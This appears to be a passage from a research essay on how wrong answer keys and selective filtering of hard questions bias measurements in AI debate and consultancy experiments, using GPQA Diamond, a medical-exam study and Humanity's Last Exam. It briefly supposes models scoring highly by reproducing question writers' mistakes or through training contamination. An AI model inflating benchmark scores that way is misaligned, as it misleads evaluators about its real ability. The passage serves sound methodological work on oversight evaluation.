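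The first clinician, a medical resident, answered every question and matched the answer key 52% of the time. The second came from a group of nine, mostly general practitioners in the United Kingdom, who individually matched it between 51% and 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither clinician matched the key, and the researchers set these aside as unreliable. If the two had erred independently, this would have happened about 70 times. The excess suggests a shared cause. The key may have been wrong, the questions may have been especially hard, or the same GPT-4 answer may have misled both clinicians. The American exam questions may also be based on treatment standards that differ from British ones.

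On the other 222 questions, a clinician recognized 92% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct and 44% of its flawed answers as flawed. The second figure is what debate experiments call wrong-side rejection. It is low for domain experts with time and a search engine, even though discarding the questions that both clinicians missed should have raised it.

The 44% figure doesn't measure how often doctors reject false arguments in general. Questions that GPT-4 gets wrong are likely to be harder than average, and a general practitioner isn't a specialist in every branch of medicine. The clinicians also worked alone, without an opposing adviser.

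For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time. The resident then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%), while the other clinicians hardly changed. Even after the warning, the clinicians endorsed well over half of GPT-4's answers. Either many of those answers were very persuasive, or some were right and the answer key was wrong.

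### What a wrong key does to a comparison

Take a question with two possible answers. Let *a* be the probability that the judge chooses the true answer and *e* the share of questions on which the key is wrong. If the true answer is always one of the two offered, a judge matches the key by being right when the key is right, or by being wrong when the key is wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

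With 8% wrong keys, a judge who is truly right 90% of the time scores

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 83.6%

and one who is right 70% of the time scores 66.8%. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 16.8. In general, the formula multiplies any gap between two judges by 1 − 2e. A perfect judge would score only 92%.

The result assumes that when the answer key is wrong, the other option is right. This may not hold when experimenters turn a four-option question into a debate, because they usually keep the official answer and only one alternative, which may also be wrong. The formula also assumes that judges are as good at finding the truth on questions with a wrong key as on the rest. This could easily fail when the question's author shared a common misconception, because specialists may recognize the misconception while lay judges share it.

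The table applies different assumptions to an expert who is right on 90% of the sound questions and a lay judge who is right on 70%.

| Key | Expert's score | Lay judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90.0% | 70.0% | 20.0 |
| 8% wrong, the other option is true | 83.6% | 66.8% | 16.8 |
| 8% wrong, neither option is true and judges split evenly | 86.8% | 68.4% | 18.4 |
| 8% wrong, experts always see the truth and lay judges never do | 82.8% | 72.4% | 10.4 |

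In the last row, a small share of wrong answer keys hides almost half of the expert's advantage. Wrong keys can also exaggerate that advantage. If specialists learned the misconception from the same textbook as the question's author, they will match the wrong key more often than a lay judge who guesses.

Wrong answer keys also increase the number of judgements an experiment needs. In the earlier calculation, detecting a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy took about 199 independent judgements per group. If 8% of the keys are wrong, those scores become 75.2% and 83.6%, and detecting the difference takes about 362 judgements per group. The extra judgements reduce random error but not the bias, because every judge is scored against the same faulty key.

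Wrong answer keys can make the judge in a consultancy seem slightly more gullible, partly because the judge accepts true arguments from advisers recorded as wrong. Suppose the judge accepts correct advisers at rate A and rejects wrong ones at rate R, and a share e of the answer keys is wrong. The measured rejection rate is then R(1 − e) + (1 − A)e. If A is 90%, R is 60% and e is 8%, the measured rate is 56% instead of 60%.

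If experimenters know e, they can reverse the main formula:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Experimenters rarely know how often the answer key is wrong. The rate at which validators disagree with it is a poor substitute, because it also counts validators' careless mistakes and questions that experts dispute. A better precaution is to have new specialists recheck the questions on which expert judges most often contradict the key, mixed with some on which they agree with it, without telling the specialists which are which.

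### Questions chosen because people failed

Wrong keys usually make experts look less superior than they are. The way researchers select hard questions can have the opposite effect.

Suppose two experts and three non-experts each have an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly. A researcher keeps only the questions that both experts got right and at least two of the non-experts got wrong. On these questions, the experts score 100% by construction and the non-experts average 25%, a 75-point gap between groups of equal ability. If new people from each group answered the same questions, both groups would score about 50%.

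GPQA's experts clearly did know more than its non-experts, so this cannot account for the whole gap on Diamond, but it does mean that the validators' own scores exaggerate the gap by an unknown amount. The experts' 65% on the complete set is a fairer baseline for experts, and the best baseline would come from having new experts and new non-experts answer the Diamond questions. Pang's group did this for QuALITY by having new readers answer a sample of questions.

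Questions were included in Diamond because specialists could answer them unaided, so an expert judge will often know the answer before either adviser speaks. Questions that specialists find difficult are a better test of how well the judge evaluates arguments, but they are also the ones on which validators disagree and the answer key is least reliable.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a capable model appears to fail when the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them, or 19%. Suppose that 4% of the questions had a wrong key and that the models never matched one. All of these would pass the filter and make up about 22% of the remaining questions. The real share must have been different, since contributors could try several versions of a question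 and models sometimes make the same mistake as a question's author. Human reviewers could then have removed some of these errors, but they had only a few minutes for each question.

The filter also makes the models look slightly worse than they are. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 helped to screen the questions, and a typed-answer question qualified only if every model failed it. When the organizers retested these models on the finished exam, they still scored between 2.7% and 8%, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt. GPT-5, a later model that had no part in the screening, scored 25.3%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a 2026 paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. Most of that increase must come from greater ability, but the earlier models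 were also at a disadvantage because the questions were chosen from those they had failed.

### Models that score higher than the validators

If a language model scores 96% on Diamond, that score can't be fairly compared with the 65% or 74% for GPQA's validators, because those figures come from the complete set, which includes many worse questions. The validators' average on Diamond itself wouldn't be a fair comparison either. Diamond includes only questions that at least one of the two validators answered correctly, so their average must be at least 50% regardless of what they know.

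A score of 96% would still say something about the key. Let *c* be the share of wrong keys that the model matches anyway. Even if it answers every sound question correctly, it can score at most 1 − e(1 − c), so

e ≤ 0.04 / (1 − c)

If the model never matches a wrong key, at most 4% of the keys can be wrong. If it matches a quarter of the wrong keys, the limit is 5.3%. For 8% to be wrong, the model would have to match at least half of the wrong keys. A high score is therefore good evidence that most of the keys are correct only if the model has no way of reproducing the author's mistakes.

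Rein suggested treating the rate of expert agreement as a ceiling, above which a rising score increasingly reflects skill at predicting question writers' mistakes. A model could learn to predict these mistakes by training on the same textbooks and picking up the same misconceptions as the writers. GPQA has also been public since 2023, so a model may have seen some of its answers in training. In either case, the model could match a wrong answer key without any sign of a problem.

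A 4% error rate on 198 questions is about eight errors, close to the seven questions that Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable. If these were largely the same questions, most of the model's errors would be disagreements with a doubtful answer key, and its accuracy on sound questions would be nearly perfect. We can't tell from the totals alone, because the model might have matched the doubtful answers and missed other questions.

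For a debate experiment, which questions those eight are matters more than the score. In an open consultancy on Diamond with an adviser this accurate, they would be the only questions on which a judge could reject a wrong answer. If the key is wrong on most of them, an expert judge who correctly agrees with the adviser will appear to have been deceived, and a lay judge who distrusts everything the adviser says will appear to have caught its errors. Before running such an experiment, researchers would need a few specialists to answer those questions again without seeing the key or the model's answer.
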